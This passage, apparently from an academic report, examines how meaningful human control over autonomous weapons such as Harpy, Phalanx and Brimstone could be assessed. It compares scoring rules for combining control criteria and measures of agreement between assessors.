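The munition gets 4 out of 5, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this situation as a failure of tracing. To fix this, an assessor could first take each person's lower score for C and D, which is 1 for the officer, 2 for the operator and 1 for the designer. The highest of these, 2, becomes the final score. This correction can never raise a score, and it lowers the score whenever the cascade hides such a gap.

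In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) considered the people involved in truck platoons one by one, which is closer to what the theory requires.

The theory does not specify how much control someone needs before it is fair to hold them responsible, so a score of 2 does not count as a failure.

### Scoring reasons and studying drivers

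Tracking is harder to score than tracing. Calvert and Mecacci wrote equations for one simulated case, in which a car gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while accounting for safety and punctuality. The equations leave out much of the theory. Calvert and Mecacci wrote that representing society's values alone would need extensive research and would still capture only a small part of reality.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) takes up a similar case. A car is following a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines prohibit overtaking. After a few seconds, a human driver takes control and overtakes. The framework represents the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers as mathematical functions and uses them to score the paths the car could take.

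The following scores from 0 to 1 are invented.

| Path | Policymaker | Cyclist | Passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The paths tie if everyone counts equally. Staying behind scores 0.78 to overtaking's 0.63 if the policymaker counts twice, while overtaking scores 0.75 to 0.58 if the passenger counts twice. The calculation makes the disagreement easy to see, but someone still has to choose the weights.

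Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), includes a similar scoring method and studies of people. Interviews with experts on automated vehicles showed that several reasons often apply at once, from social norms to immediate driving decisions, and that they depend on context. This makes it difficult to write a fixed list of reasons that a car must track.

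Suryana also studied users of Tesla's partially automated driving systems. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) compares how well the system tracked users' reasons with how safe they felt and how much they trusted it. Tracking did not always match perceived safety or trust. For instance, a car that failed to brake or change lanes as its driver wanted did not necessarily make the driver feel unsafe. Asking operators whether they feel comfortable with a weapon would therefore be a poor way to measure tracking.

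In a driving-simulator experiment, Suryana compared drivers' own sense of control with measurements of their behaviour. The measurements captured some aspects of tracking in particular events, but could not establish tracing. A driver who pulls against the steering wheel probably wants to do something the car isn't doing, but the pull doesn't show whether she knows she is responsible.

Suryana also suggests that people supervising an automated car will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If the same is true of weapons, an operator who scores well for moral awareness after training may score badly at the moment of the strike after watching an uneventful screen for two hours.

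### What carries over to weapons

Cyclists and passengers want different things, but they are subject to the same traffic laws and nobody normally wants a crash. In an attack, the enemy wants the weapon to fail and may use decoys to exploit any mistake in what the weapon tracks.

People also disagree more about which reasons count in war than in driving. The laws of war are the best available list, but adding up scores would misrepresent some of them, because no military gain can justify deliberately attacking civilians. In driving, by contrast, it may be reasonable to let a passenger's hurry outweigh a small inconvenience to a cyclist.

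Cars also produce far more usable evidence than weapons do. Calvert and colleagues cite estimates of many hundreds of millions of miles driven in cars with at least partial automation and of one accident every 42,017 miles, though they warn that such figures vary widely. Armies fire some munitions in large numbers, but the enemy keeps adapting and nobody may ever inspect what a munition hit. Public investigators could establish when the Uber car detected the pedestrian, but an army might keep the equivalent data secret.

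A tracking score based on everyday use is therefore unlikely to work for weapons. Tests with paired scenes could still work on a range or in a simulator, but they would cover only the facts that testers thought to vary. The scale of closeness is also a useful reminder to ask about lawmakers and commanders as well as the operator.

Tracing may be easier to assess for weapons than for cars. Almost anyone with a licence can buy a partially automated car without training, but an army can require officers to pass a test before they use a munition and can record who approved each launch. An outsider would still need access to the test results and launch records.

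*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) turns the two conditions into four properties that an assessor can check without a score. The questions about the munition are illustrations.

| Property | Question about a munition |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system should operate | Has anyone specified where it may attack and when it must break off? |
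| People and machines have compatible pictures of the system and its surroundings | Do the boundary and target profile in its software match what the officer thinks she set? |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Could the person who would get the blame have stopped or restricted it? |
| Clear links connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible | Do records connect each strike to the person who approved the settings? |

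These properties probably transfer better than the numbers because they don't depend on traffic data or on weighing one person's reasons against another's. The third would also expose an arrangement in which a junior operator takes the blame for a weapon she had no time to stop.

### Whether the scores add anything

One objection to the cascade is that it only turns an expert's opinion into a number. Santoni de Sio and colleagues partly agree, writing that notions such as responsibility "are not meant to be quantified" and will always keep a qualitative element. They tested their framework mostly through desk research and simulations, with little feedback from real roads.

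This objection applies less to the cascade than to an average. The cascade only compares scores, so it doesn't require the step from 1 to 2 to be as big as the step from 4 to 5. But it does require a 2 for understanding to be as bad as a 2 for moral awareness, which seems hard to show. Two engineers may also use the numbers differently unless the table defines each score.

Assessors could define the scores for understanding using a test of whether officers can predict what the weapon will do. An officer might need to predict nearly all the unusual cases correctly to score 5, and could score no more than 2 if she got most of them wrong. Someone else could then check the evidence behind the score.

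That is much harder for moral awareness. An officer who knows what the assessor wants to hear can say that she feels responsible, and it is unclear what she would have to do to earn a 4 instead of a 3. The sceptic is largely right here, and a written finding would be more honest than a score. For example, the assessor could report that the officer signed the launch order and named herself as responsible, but thought that the designers would answer for a mistaken match. A reviewer could then change her orders or training, for instance, but would not know from a 3 what to fix.

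## Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone held against the criteria

An assessor who prefers written findings to scores can try that approach on weapons already in service. Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone are good test cases because each can attack a target that no person individually chose. Test data and rules of engagement are mostly secret, so how the three weapons work is much easier to find out than how often they make mistakes.

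The table draws mainly on SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) and, for Harpy, on *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), which two academics compiled from public material.

| Feature | Harpy | Phalanx | Dual-Mode Brimstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Radar signals on stored frequencies | Objects on course for the ship, within a set range of speeds | Armoured vehicles, recognised by radar |
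| Area | A search area set before launch, up to 200 km away | The approaches to the ship | A search area set before launch, or a target marked by laser |
| Duration | Up to nine hours in a newer version | As long as the crew leaves the automatic mode on | One flight, without loitering |
| Chance to abort | Breaks off by itself if the radar switches off | The operator can stop it | The operator can guide it by laser, but not in an area search |
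| Usual setting | Enemy air defences, often far behind the front | At sea, as a last defence | Land battles |

### Harpy and its successors

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew sets the search area and the radio frequencies, then launches the munition from a canister on a truck. It flies to the area by itself, circles, and dives at a matching signal. Watts and Bode conclude that it can do this without an operator supervising the attack.

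Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling when the enemy switches the radar off, so the "abort attack" function that IAI advertises isn't evidence that the operator can intervene. The enemy's radar crew can stop an attack, but the officer who launched the munition may have no way to do so. IAI has developed a data link through which an operator could choose targets, so some Harpys may allow more control than the basic version.

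The original Harpy's maximum search time is unclear. SIPRI gives nine hours for the newer Harpy NG. Watts and Bode give the same figure for the original, but they also say that the NG flies for longer, and their source is an IAI web page that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite for the NG, so the original's limit is probably shorter than nine hours. A crew that used the NG's full endurance could know very little about who would be near the radar at the end of the flight.

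An assessor has to specify which version of the Harpy she is judging, because later ones differ significantly from the original. The Mini Harpy adds a camera, so when its receiver detects a radar, the operator can look at the target and approve or stop the attack, but the munition can also attack by itself. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cites the Mini Harpy among loitering munitions that risk becoming lethal autonomous weapons. By SIPRI's description, the original Harpy already was one, because it operated completely autonomously after launch.

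IAI's Harop is harder to classify. SIPRI lists it as one of only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets fully autonomously, but IAI says an operator selects the target on video and can call off the attack. Both descriptions could be right if Harop has more than one mode. Watts and Bode warn that armed forces may never have used some of the functions in their catalogue.

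The operator's camera also lets Harop attack a much wider range of targets than Harpy can. In 2016, according to an Armenian defence ministry spokesman, Azerbaijan used a Harop to attack a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. The basic Harpy could not have picked out the bus, because it detects only radar signals. More human control over each strike can therefore come with looser limits on what the weapon may hit.

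### How Phalanx chooses what to shoot

Phalanx is an American gun that shoots down missiles shortly before they reach a ship. According to SIPRI, its control system checks whether an object is getting closer, and the gun fires only if the object's present path would hit the ship and its speed falls within a range the crew can adjust.

If the crew sets the speed range at 200 to 1,000 metres per second, an airliner flying past at 250 m/s passes the speed test but not the path test, so the gun ignores it. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship at the same speed could pass both. Many missile defences can send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but SIPRI notes that this equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. Air-defence crews generally also enter the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and use them to work out where it is safe to fire.

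SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire unless the operator stops them, because they are the last line of defence. However, it found too little public information to compare the rules that crews follow. A missile travelling at 300 m/s covers its last 3 km in ten seconds. An operator can turn the gun off when a friendly aircraft is due, but can hardly consider each shot.

A finding about Phalanx on a ship does not automatically apply to the land-based version. SIPRI considers the risk of hitting the wrong thing higher on land than at sea. Some air defences on ships can also fire at fast attack boats, which usually have people aboard.

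### Brimstone's two modes

Brimstone is a British missile for attacking armoured vehicles. An earlier version worked only by searching for its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. The resulting missile, Dual-Mode Brimstone, also kept the original mode.

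Before Brimstone searches an area, the operator defines where it may attack, considers whether civilians or friendly forces are there, and sets limits such as altitude and minimum flight time. The missile then looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can coordinate so that they don't all hit the same vehicle. Because Brimstone can't loiter, the operator needs good reason to think the area contains targets, or the missile will be wasted. Harpy's crew can launch with much less information because Harpy can loiter until a radar appears.

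SIPRI writes that Dual-Mode Brimstone has no "human-in-the-loop" mode, while the manufacturer says that the optional laser provides one. They seem to disagree mainly about the label, since both accept that an operator can guide the missile with a laser.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises SIPRI's survey, describes loitering weapons as the only "offensive" type known to find and attack targets autonomously. Brimstone, which can search an area for targets, appears to be a counterexample. Its omission probably reflects SIPRI's decision to leave guided missiles out of its main survey, largely because there were too many to cover.

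### What others have concluded

There is broad agreement that Phalanx can be acceptable at sea. Horowitz and Scharre don't name any of the three weapons, but their account of supervised defensive systems fits Phalanx. They think the crew of such a system controls it by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch it on, and turning it off if circumstances change. Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx as a weapon their exception for defence could cover. The Pentagon exempts supervised defensive systems from its senior review, but Sharkey's stricter scheme would reject them.

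Article 36 was more cautious in 2013. In its paper on British policy, which cites Phalanx in a footnote, it neither condemned such guns nor accepted the usual argument for them as sufficient. In a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), it said that some deployed weapons already made the final choice of target, and that giving them more freedom of movement would turn them into "killer robots". Harpy already made that choice and had that freedom of movement, so it would presumably have counted as one.

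The British government saw less of a problem. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a transcript of a Commons debate, records a minister saying that a few defensive systems could operate automatically but that a person always set the parameters. He also repeated a pledge that no planned offensive system would be able to attack without involving a human. Brimstone is an offensive weapon, and when it searches an area, nobody chooses which vehicle it hits. The government could reply that Brimstone was not a planned system and that the operator who sets the search area is involved, but the pledge rules out very little if setting an area counts as involvement.

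The clearest disagreement is over Brimstone. A 2011 British doctrine note, quoted by Article 36, suggested that data from Brimstone and another missile, ALARM, could help build unmanned aircraft that attack autonomously where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little else around. It said the data would probably be of little help in towns or near coasts. The note therefore treats a narrow profile in a simple setting as a reasonable basis for autonomous attacks.

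Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree because they see a "missing link" between the operator's decision to search an area and the strike on a particular vehicle, so Brimstone appears to choose the target. They call this a borderline case but refuse to make it an exception to their strict default. Horowitz and Scharre would probably be more lenient, since they think people can control a weapon they can't recall, as long as trained operators understand how it will behave. All of them could agree on how Brimstone works and still disagree about whether an informed decision to launch can replace a decision to hit a particular vehicle.

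Harpy has received less attention as an individual weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the Harpy NG only as an example of loitering, one of their reasons for requiring more human control. SIPRI describes Harpy's functions but does not judge whether they leave humans enough control. For the autonomous functions of guided missiles, it refers readers to Heather Roff's 2016 dataset, which lists capabilities and also contains no such judgement.

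In its 2025 paper, the most recent assessment, the ICRC judges classes of weapon, as the other general assessments do. It cites supervised close-in guns as an example of the limits that armed forces already observe, but says that these limits do not resolve every humanitarian, ethical and legal concern. It includes loitering munitions among the developments that could erode these limits. A Harpy that attacks unsupervised would be an exception even to current practice, since people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

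### The three weapons against five conditions

The next table applies five common conditions to the basic Harpy, to Phalanx in automatic mode on open water, and to Dual-Mode Brimstone. "Met" means public information supports the condition in that setting. "Depends on use" means the answer changes with the mode or circumstances, and "not shown" means public information does not establish it. A cell marked "published" applies a named source's judgement of the weapon or its class, although the source did not use these labels. A cell marked "illustration" is not based on such a judgement.

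| Condition | Harpy | Phalanx | Brimstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Depends on use: it reacts only to stored frequencies, but any matching radar in the area may trigger it. Illustration | Met: only fast objects on course for the ship trigger it. Illustration | Depends on use: a laser fixes the target, but an area search may find any armoured vehicle. Illustration |
| User information | Not shown: it has no camera, so its crew may not know what is beside the radar. Illustration | Met: Horowitz and Scharre think that crews of such systems know enough to act lawfully. Published | Depends on use: the operator assesses the area, which may change before the missile arrives. Illustration |
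| Time to intervene | Not shown: it can attack unsupervised, and its advertised abort function responds only to the radar. Illustration | Depends on use: Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto but concede that some attacks are too fast for people. Published | Depends on use: SIPRI finds full autonomy after launch unless the operator uses the laser. Published |
| Limits on area and duration | Depends on use: for Amoroso and Tamburrini, limits are enough only if they make each target traceable to a person's choice. Published | Met: it protects one ship, and the crew can turn it off. Illustration | Depends on use: the search is short, but the operator decides how large the area is. Illustration |
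| Accountability | Not shown: it is unclear who would answer for a strike on the wrong radar. Illustration | Met: Horowitz and Scharre hold crews accountable because they make informed decisions. Published | Depends on use: Amoroso and Tamburrini find a missing link in area searches. Published |

Phalanx meets the criteria best of the three, even though it gives people the least time. Its crew can accept this because almost nothing except an incoming missile fits the target profile and they can see what is around the ship. If the ship sailed towards a busy airport, Phalanx would no longer clearly meet the criteria for predictability and limits on use.

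Harpy's target profile may be as narrow as Phalanx's, but it does much worse against the criteria. A missile about to hit the ship is dangerous wherever it comes from, and shooting it down over open sea is unlikely to hurt a civilian. A radar may be an equally lawful target, but the harm from attacking it depends on who is nearby, and Harpy's crew may be 200 km away and have launched it hours earlier.

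Harpy may still meet the criteria marked "not shown". Its users may watch the area with other aircraft, limit the search to a few minutes or fit the data link. An official with the mission plans could change several of Harpy's cells to "met", but an outsider has no good reason to do so.

Brimstone's result in every row depends on its mode. In laser-guided mode, a person picks a vehicle and can take account of what is beside it. In area-search mode, that person has to make this judgement beforehand for every armoured vehicle the missile might find. A weapons review that approved "Brimstone" without specifying the mode would leave out the most important fact about how much control its users have.

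Stricter standards would change some of the favourable cells too. An assessor who required published error rates would write "not shown" for predictability in all three columns. The report that Brimstone rejects buses, for example, omits how many buses it was tested on and in what weather. Phalanx's mark for accountability rests on an argument about who ought to answer for a mistake, so an assessor who wanted to see procedures, as Article 36 does, would have to write "not shown" there as well.

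### Did the authors fit the criteria to accepted weapons?

Phalanx's good result may do little to confirm that the criteria are right, because some authors chose their criteria with such weapons in mind. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that uncontroversial weapons could pass, and Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS will reduce diplomatic resistance.

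A lack of controversy is also weak evidence that a weapon is acceptable. Phalanx may have drawn few objections because crews mostly used it at sea against missiles. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them. The British doctrine note used experience with existing missiles to support the idea of unmanned aircraft that attack by themselves, which shows how acceptance can spread from one weapon to another. Article 36 feared this kind of "slippery slope" towards less human control.

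Still, existing practice is a reasonable place to start. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, and few of them would join a treaty that took those defences away. The stronger argument, from Horowitz and Scharre, is that people are mainly worried about future weapons, so a definition that excludes large numbers of current ones has probably failed to identify what is new. Even the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, treats current practice as evidence that armed forces can limit these weapons.

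This defence works if the criteria record why people accepted Phalanx, which is that it fires at incoming missiles, usually over open water, with someone ready to turn it off. Its long service is not a reason in itself. A navy that wanted to use it in a harbour would then have to make a new case for it, and so would the makers of another weapon that merely resembled it.

Criteria drawn from accepted weapons should also be tested on cases they were not designed to accommodate. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal does reasonably well here. They accept Phalanx but reject Brimstone's area search, although Britain has the missile in service, so they did not simply write rules that every existing weapon could pass.

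They also use Brimstone to dispute the claim that existing practice is uncontroversial. In their view, the change for Afghanistan shows that even the main users of such missiles have doubts about offensive autonomy. The change is good evidence that British forces wanted a person to choose the target in that war, but weaker evidence about what the law requires, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law and Britain kept the area search when it added the laser.

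## Passing every condition or reaching a total score

Phalanx on open water met four of the five conditions, but whether it met the fifth, time to intervene, depended on how the crew used it. If it failed the fifth, it would fail overall under a conjunctive rule, which requires a system to meet every condition. It could still pass under a weighted index, where good scores on the other four could make up for a bad one.

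### Five ways to combine scores

An assessor who has scored a weapon from 0 to 1 on each condition can combine the scores in several ways. In the table, x is a score, t is a threshold, m is a minimum level, w is a weight and n is the number of conditions. The weights add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Trade-offs between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all (conjunctive) | Pass if x<sub>i</sub> ≥ t<sub>i</sub> for every condition i | None |
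| Lowest score | min(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) | None |
| Weighted sum | w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> | Always possible, at a constant rate |
| Geometric mean | x<sub>1</sub><sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × x<sub>n</sub><sup>w<sub>n</sub></sup> | Possible, but a very low score is hard to offset |
| Mixed | Fail if any x<sub>i</sub> < m<sub>i</sub>, otherwise the weighted sum | None below the minimums, constant above them |

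The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in a weighted sum set how much gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. People tend to read weights as measures of importance, but anyone who uses such an index accepts these trade-offs, whether or not they mean to. For example, if information has a weight of 0.4 and the ability to stop the weapon has a weight of 0.2, losing 0.1 on information lowers the total as much as losing 0.2 on stopping.

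The choice of rule can change the findings. *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen, 2020) examines surveys of populist attitudes from 12 countries. Most researchers define a populist as someone who holds several views together, such as hostility to elites and a belief that the people should decide. Many of them then average the scores, so a person with no hostility to elites can still be classed as a populist. Wuttke and colleagues found that using rules that matched the definition sometimes overturned earlier results. They prefer to use a person's lowest score across the views, following the political scientist Gary Goertz. More generally, they advise that the formula should have the same structure as the concept, so an assessor has to decide what kind of concept human control is.

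### A worked comparison

The scores of these two munitions are invented.

| Condition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| User information | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ability to stop the weapon | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Limits on area and duration | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, A's average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.70. Its geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9)<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 0.52. B's average and geometric mean are both 0.60.

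| Rule | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | B |
| Pass all, with thresholds of 0.5 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Mixed, with minimums of 0.5 | Fails | 0.60 | B |

The geometric mean penalises A for its low stopping score but does not rule A out. A would overtake B if that score rose from 0.1 to 0.18. The ranking also depends on where the scale starts. If the assessors had added 1 to every score, so that the scale ran from 1 to 2, the geometric mean would favour A, by about 1.66 to 1.60, although nothing about the weapons had changed. The geometric mean therefore makes sense only if 0 stands for a complete absence of the thing measured. The other rules give the same ranking on either scale, as long as the assessors also add 1 to the thresholds and minimums.

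A's average may also be too high because it counts the same strength more than once. The OECD warns that this happens when two indicators in an index largely measure the same thing. Kwik argues that predictability partly results from other conditions, so three of A's scores could be high mainly because its search area is small.

### The case for requiring every condition

Suppose both munitions are on a two-hour search, and the score for stopping is the share of trials in which an abort order worked in time. An ambulance pulls up beside the radar as the munition begins its dive. The operator sees it, understands what will happen and orders an abort. With A, the order works one time in ten. She is well informed but can rarely stop the strike, so it would be odd to say that she controls it better than an operator of B, whose order works six times in ten. The rules that favour B fit the idea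 of control better here. B is still not a good weapon, and a reviewer who required 0.9 for stopping would reject both.

Roff and Moyes describe a person with the opposite problem, who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them to and so has the power to act but lacks knowledge. Control requires both, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

Someone who prefers averages could give stopping more weight, and B would rank first once that weight exceeded 0.375. But changing the weights moves the problem to another condition. If stopping had a weight of 0.5, a munition that scored 1.0 for stopping and 0.2 for everything else would tie with B at 0.60, even though its operator would hardly know what he was stopping.

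Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* observes that a clear line of responsibility is important but does not affect how an autonomous system performs. If a weighted index counts accountability, complete launch records could therefore raise the total for a munition that nobody can stop.

Assessors already use a strict rule for some serious wrongs. Goertz (2022) quotes Wallace's study of how captors treated prisoners of war, which covered six kinds of abuse, including execution, torture and hazardous labour. Because any one of them could be a war crime, Wallace set the overall level of abuse at the worst of the six, so decent food could not make up for torture. But the comparison supports the conjunctive rule only for indispensable conditions, and people still disagree about whether a way to stop the weapon is one of them.

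### How mistakes accumulate

When a system must meet every condition, one mistake by an assessor can reject a good system. If assessors judge each of four conditions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a system that meets all four passes only 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of the time. With ten conditions, the figure drops to 35%, which is a good reason to keep lists short.

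One response is to accept a system that meets any three of the four conditions. *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney, 2004) describes concepts of this kind, which require a certain number of features from a list but no particular one. Another response is to keep requiring all four conditions and have three independent assessors judge each one by majority vote, which raises the accuracy of each judgement from 90% to 97.2%.

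| Rule | Chance that a system meeting all four passes | Chance that a system meeting only three passes |
|---|---|---|
| All four, one assessor | 66% | 7% |
| Three of four, one assessor | 95% | 75% |
| All four, majority of three assessors | 89% | 3% |

Relaxing the rule approves most of the good systems that the strict rule rejects, but it also approves three-quarters of those that fail a condition, even if that condition is the ability to stop the weapon. Better evidence on each condition reduces both kinds of error. Three assessors would help much less than the table suggests if they all read the same flawed test report, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The original 66% would also change if one assessor's errors across the four conditions were linked. In the extreme case, where the assessor gets all four judgements right or all four wrong, a good system passes 90% of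 the time.

Taking the lowest score has a similar weakness. Suppose B's true score is 0.6 on every condition, but each measurement comes out at either 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance. The lowest of the four will be 0.5 unless all four come out at 0.7, so the rule understates B 15 times out of 16. An average is less affected because the errors tend to cancel out.

These objections are serious, since sailors could die if a ship's missile defence is wrongly rejected. But a navy can usually run more tests after a rejection, whereas it may discover a wrong approval only when the weapon hits the wrong target. The arithmetic supports checking conditions more than once more strongly than it supports letting one condition offset another.

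### When one condition can stand in for another

A harder problem with requiring a weapon to pass every condition is that some conditions can partly replace others. A missile that reaches a small, recently checked area in 20 seconds hardly needs an abort function, so a fixed threshold for the ability to stop an attack would be too strict for that missile or too lax for a munition that searches for two hours. The same problem arises with target profiles and search areas, because a narrower profile can partly make up for a larger area.

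A weighted sum lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another, but always at the same rate. The OECD's handbook says that adding scores is legitimate only if the trade-off between any two indicators does not depend on the others. That condition is not met here, because the amount of information worth giving up for a better abort link depends on how long the weapon flies. The handbook's example is air pollution research in which several acidifying substances together harmed plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. A long flight and a jammed radio link may likewise be much worse together than their separate scores suggest.

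Goertz and Mahoney offer a more suitable structure, in which one condition is necessary and either of two others can complete it. Applied to a weapon, it could require predictability and information, plus either a way to stop the weapon or tight limits on area and duration. With scores, "and" becomes the lowest value and "or" the highest:

control = min(predictability, information, max(stopping, limits))

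This gives A a score of 0.9 and B 0.6, which reverses the result of the lowest-score rule. That is reasonable if A is the 20-second missile, but not if A is searching a desert for two hours and got 0.9 for its limits because few people live there. An ambulance could still arrive in that time. The formula works only if a high score for limits means that the attack will be over before anyone is likely to need to stop it.

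A framework could also keep the rule that every condition must be met, but vary the threshold for one condition according to another. For example, it might require no abort function for attacks that last under 30 seconds, an abort function scoring at least 0.5 for attacks of up to ten minutes, and one scoring at least 0.95 for longer attacks. These figures are invented, and choosing real ones would be contentious, but reviewers could see in advance how much one condition had to improve when another got worse.

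Strength in one condition should not always make up for weakness in another. Emily Defina argues in Grounded Curiosity that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for the user's control at the point of use. If she is right, a thorough design review cannot compensate for a commander launching a weapon without knowing what is in the target area.

An assessor can also allow substitution within a single condition. The Human Development Index, for example, averages two measures of schooling, and the United Nations Development Programme acknowledges in notes quoted by Goertz that one can completely replace the other. An assessor could treat drone video and a patrol's report as interchangeable sources of information about the valley, while still requiring a minimum for information as a whole.

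### Which rule each framework uses

Some researchers on democracy set a minimum level before they judge quality. In a passage that Goertz quotes, the political scientist Arend Lijphart argues that it makes no sense to rate the quality of democracy in a country that falls below some institutional minimum, though he is not sure where that minimum lies. The ICRC (2022) takes a similar approach to weapons, with its prohibitions as the minimum and "a combination of" limits for weapons that are not prohibited.

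Article 36 leaves room for a minimum too, since it accepts that some technologies might not allow enough control whatever procedures surround them.

Few frameworks name their rule, so most entries in the next table are inferences from wording.

| Framework | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Pass all | Three "essential components" |
| Sharkey | Pass all | Full awareness, deliberation and a quick abort, with no exceptions |
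| iPRAW | Pass all | Understanding and intervention, in both design and use |
| US directive | Pass all | Officials verify every requirement, unless the deputy secretary waives their review |
| Delft theory | Pass all | Both tracking and tracing |
| Delft cascade | Lowest score | A low row limits every row below it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Pass all, with a moving threshold | The required level of supervision depends on the situation |
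| Boulanin and colleagues | Mixed | All three kinds of control, but one can "compensate for" what another leaves unpredictable |
| Kwik | Mixed | Later elements depend on earlier ones, but tighter limits can partly replace understanding |
| Article 36 | Mixed | Tests that interact, with possible outright failures |
| ICRC | Mixed | Prohibitions, then a combination of limits |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Mixed | Prohibitions, then an open list of measures |
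| China's 2022 paper, on unacceptable weapons | Any one is enough | A weapon escapes the category if it lacks one of five features |

None of these frameworks adds up weighted scores. Those with a mixed rule use an overall judgement instead, which avoids arbitrary weights but gives reviewers little help in reaching the same answer. They also rarely specify how far one control can make up for another.

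China's paper counts a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five listed features. This test is lenient, because a weapon that lacks any one of them is not classed as unacceptable. Requiring all five would be strict if the list described an acceptable weapon, so a negotiator who saw only the words "all of the following" could mistake the test for a demanding one.

### Why meeting every condition may not be enough

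Goertz and Mahoney distinguish conditions that are individually necessary from conditions that are also jointly sufficient. If a condition is necessary, a weapon that truly fails it is not under control. Meeting every condition guarantees control only if the list is complete. Article 36's four elements do not mention training, for instance, so a weapon could satisfy all four even if its crew could not use it properly.

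A system can also pass every separate threshold and still be too unreliable overall. To stop a mistaken strike, an operator may need an alert, the ability to recognise the mistake and a working radio link. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the threshold for each is 90%, all three pass, but the operator stops only about 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>) of mistaken strikes. An assessor who wants 90% overall has to test the whole sequence or require about 97% at each step.

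Different people may also meet different conditions, as in the Delft cascade. If an analyst knows about the clinic beside the radar and an operator in another building has the abort button, the operator can't act on what the analyst knows unless the analyst's warning arrives before the munition dives.

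## Whether different assessors reach the same result

If experts disagree about whether a munition is under human control, its approval may depend on which of them reviews it. There appears to be no published study in which independent assessors scored the same weapon or scenario for human control, so outsiders don't know how often assessors would disagree under any of the frameworks. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 exercise at SIPRI and an experiment on a related legal judgement.

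### Why 75% agreement can be poor

Suppose two assessors judge the same 40 systems without consulting each other. The figures are invented.

| | Second assessor passes it | Second assessor fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes it | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| First assessor fails it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The two assessors agree on 30 of the 40 systems, or 75%. But each passes 31 systems (77.5%). If they chose at random at that rate, both would pass about 60% of the systems (0.775<sup>2</sup>) and both would fail about 5% (0.225<sup>2</sup>), so they would still agree on about 65%.

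Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.750 − 0.651) ÷ (1 − 0.651), or about 0.28. The two assessors agree especially poorly on the systems that matter most for safety. Of the 14 systems that at least one assessor failed, both failed only 4.

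Kappa also depends on the mix of systems. If the two assessors had both passed 15 systems and both failed another 15, with the same ten disagreements, they would still agree on 75%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.50. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as kappa.

Forty systems is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.28 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the assessors might agree no more often than they would by chance. Armed forces don't have hundreds of different autonomous weapons, so a good study would probably need invented scenarios as well.

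Two assessors can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. If one fails a munition because nobody can stop it and the other because its search area is too large, this appears in the table as agreement. A separate kappa for each condition would show the difference.

### Three sources of disagreement

Assessors may disagree about what counts as the system. One might examine only a loitering munition, while another might take a broader view, as Wood would, and include the surveillance drone and the officer who studies its video.

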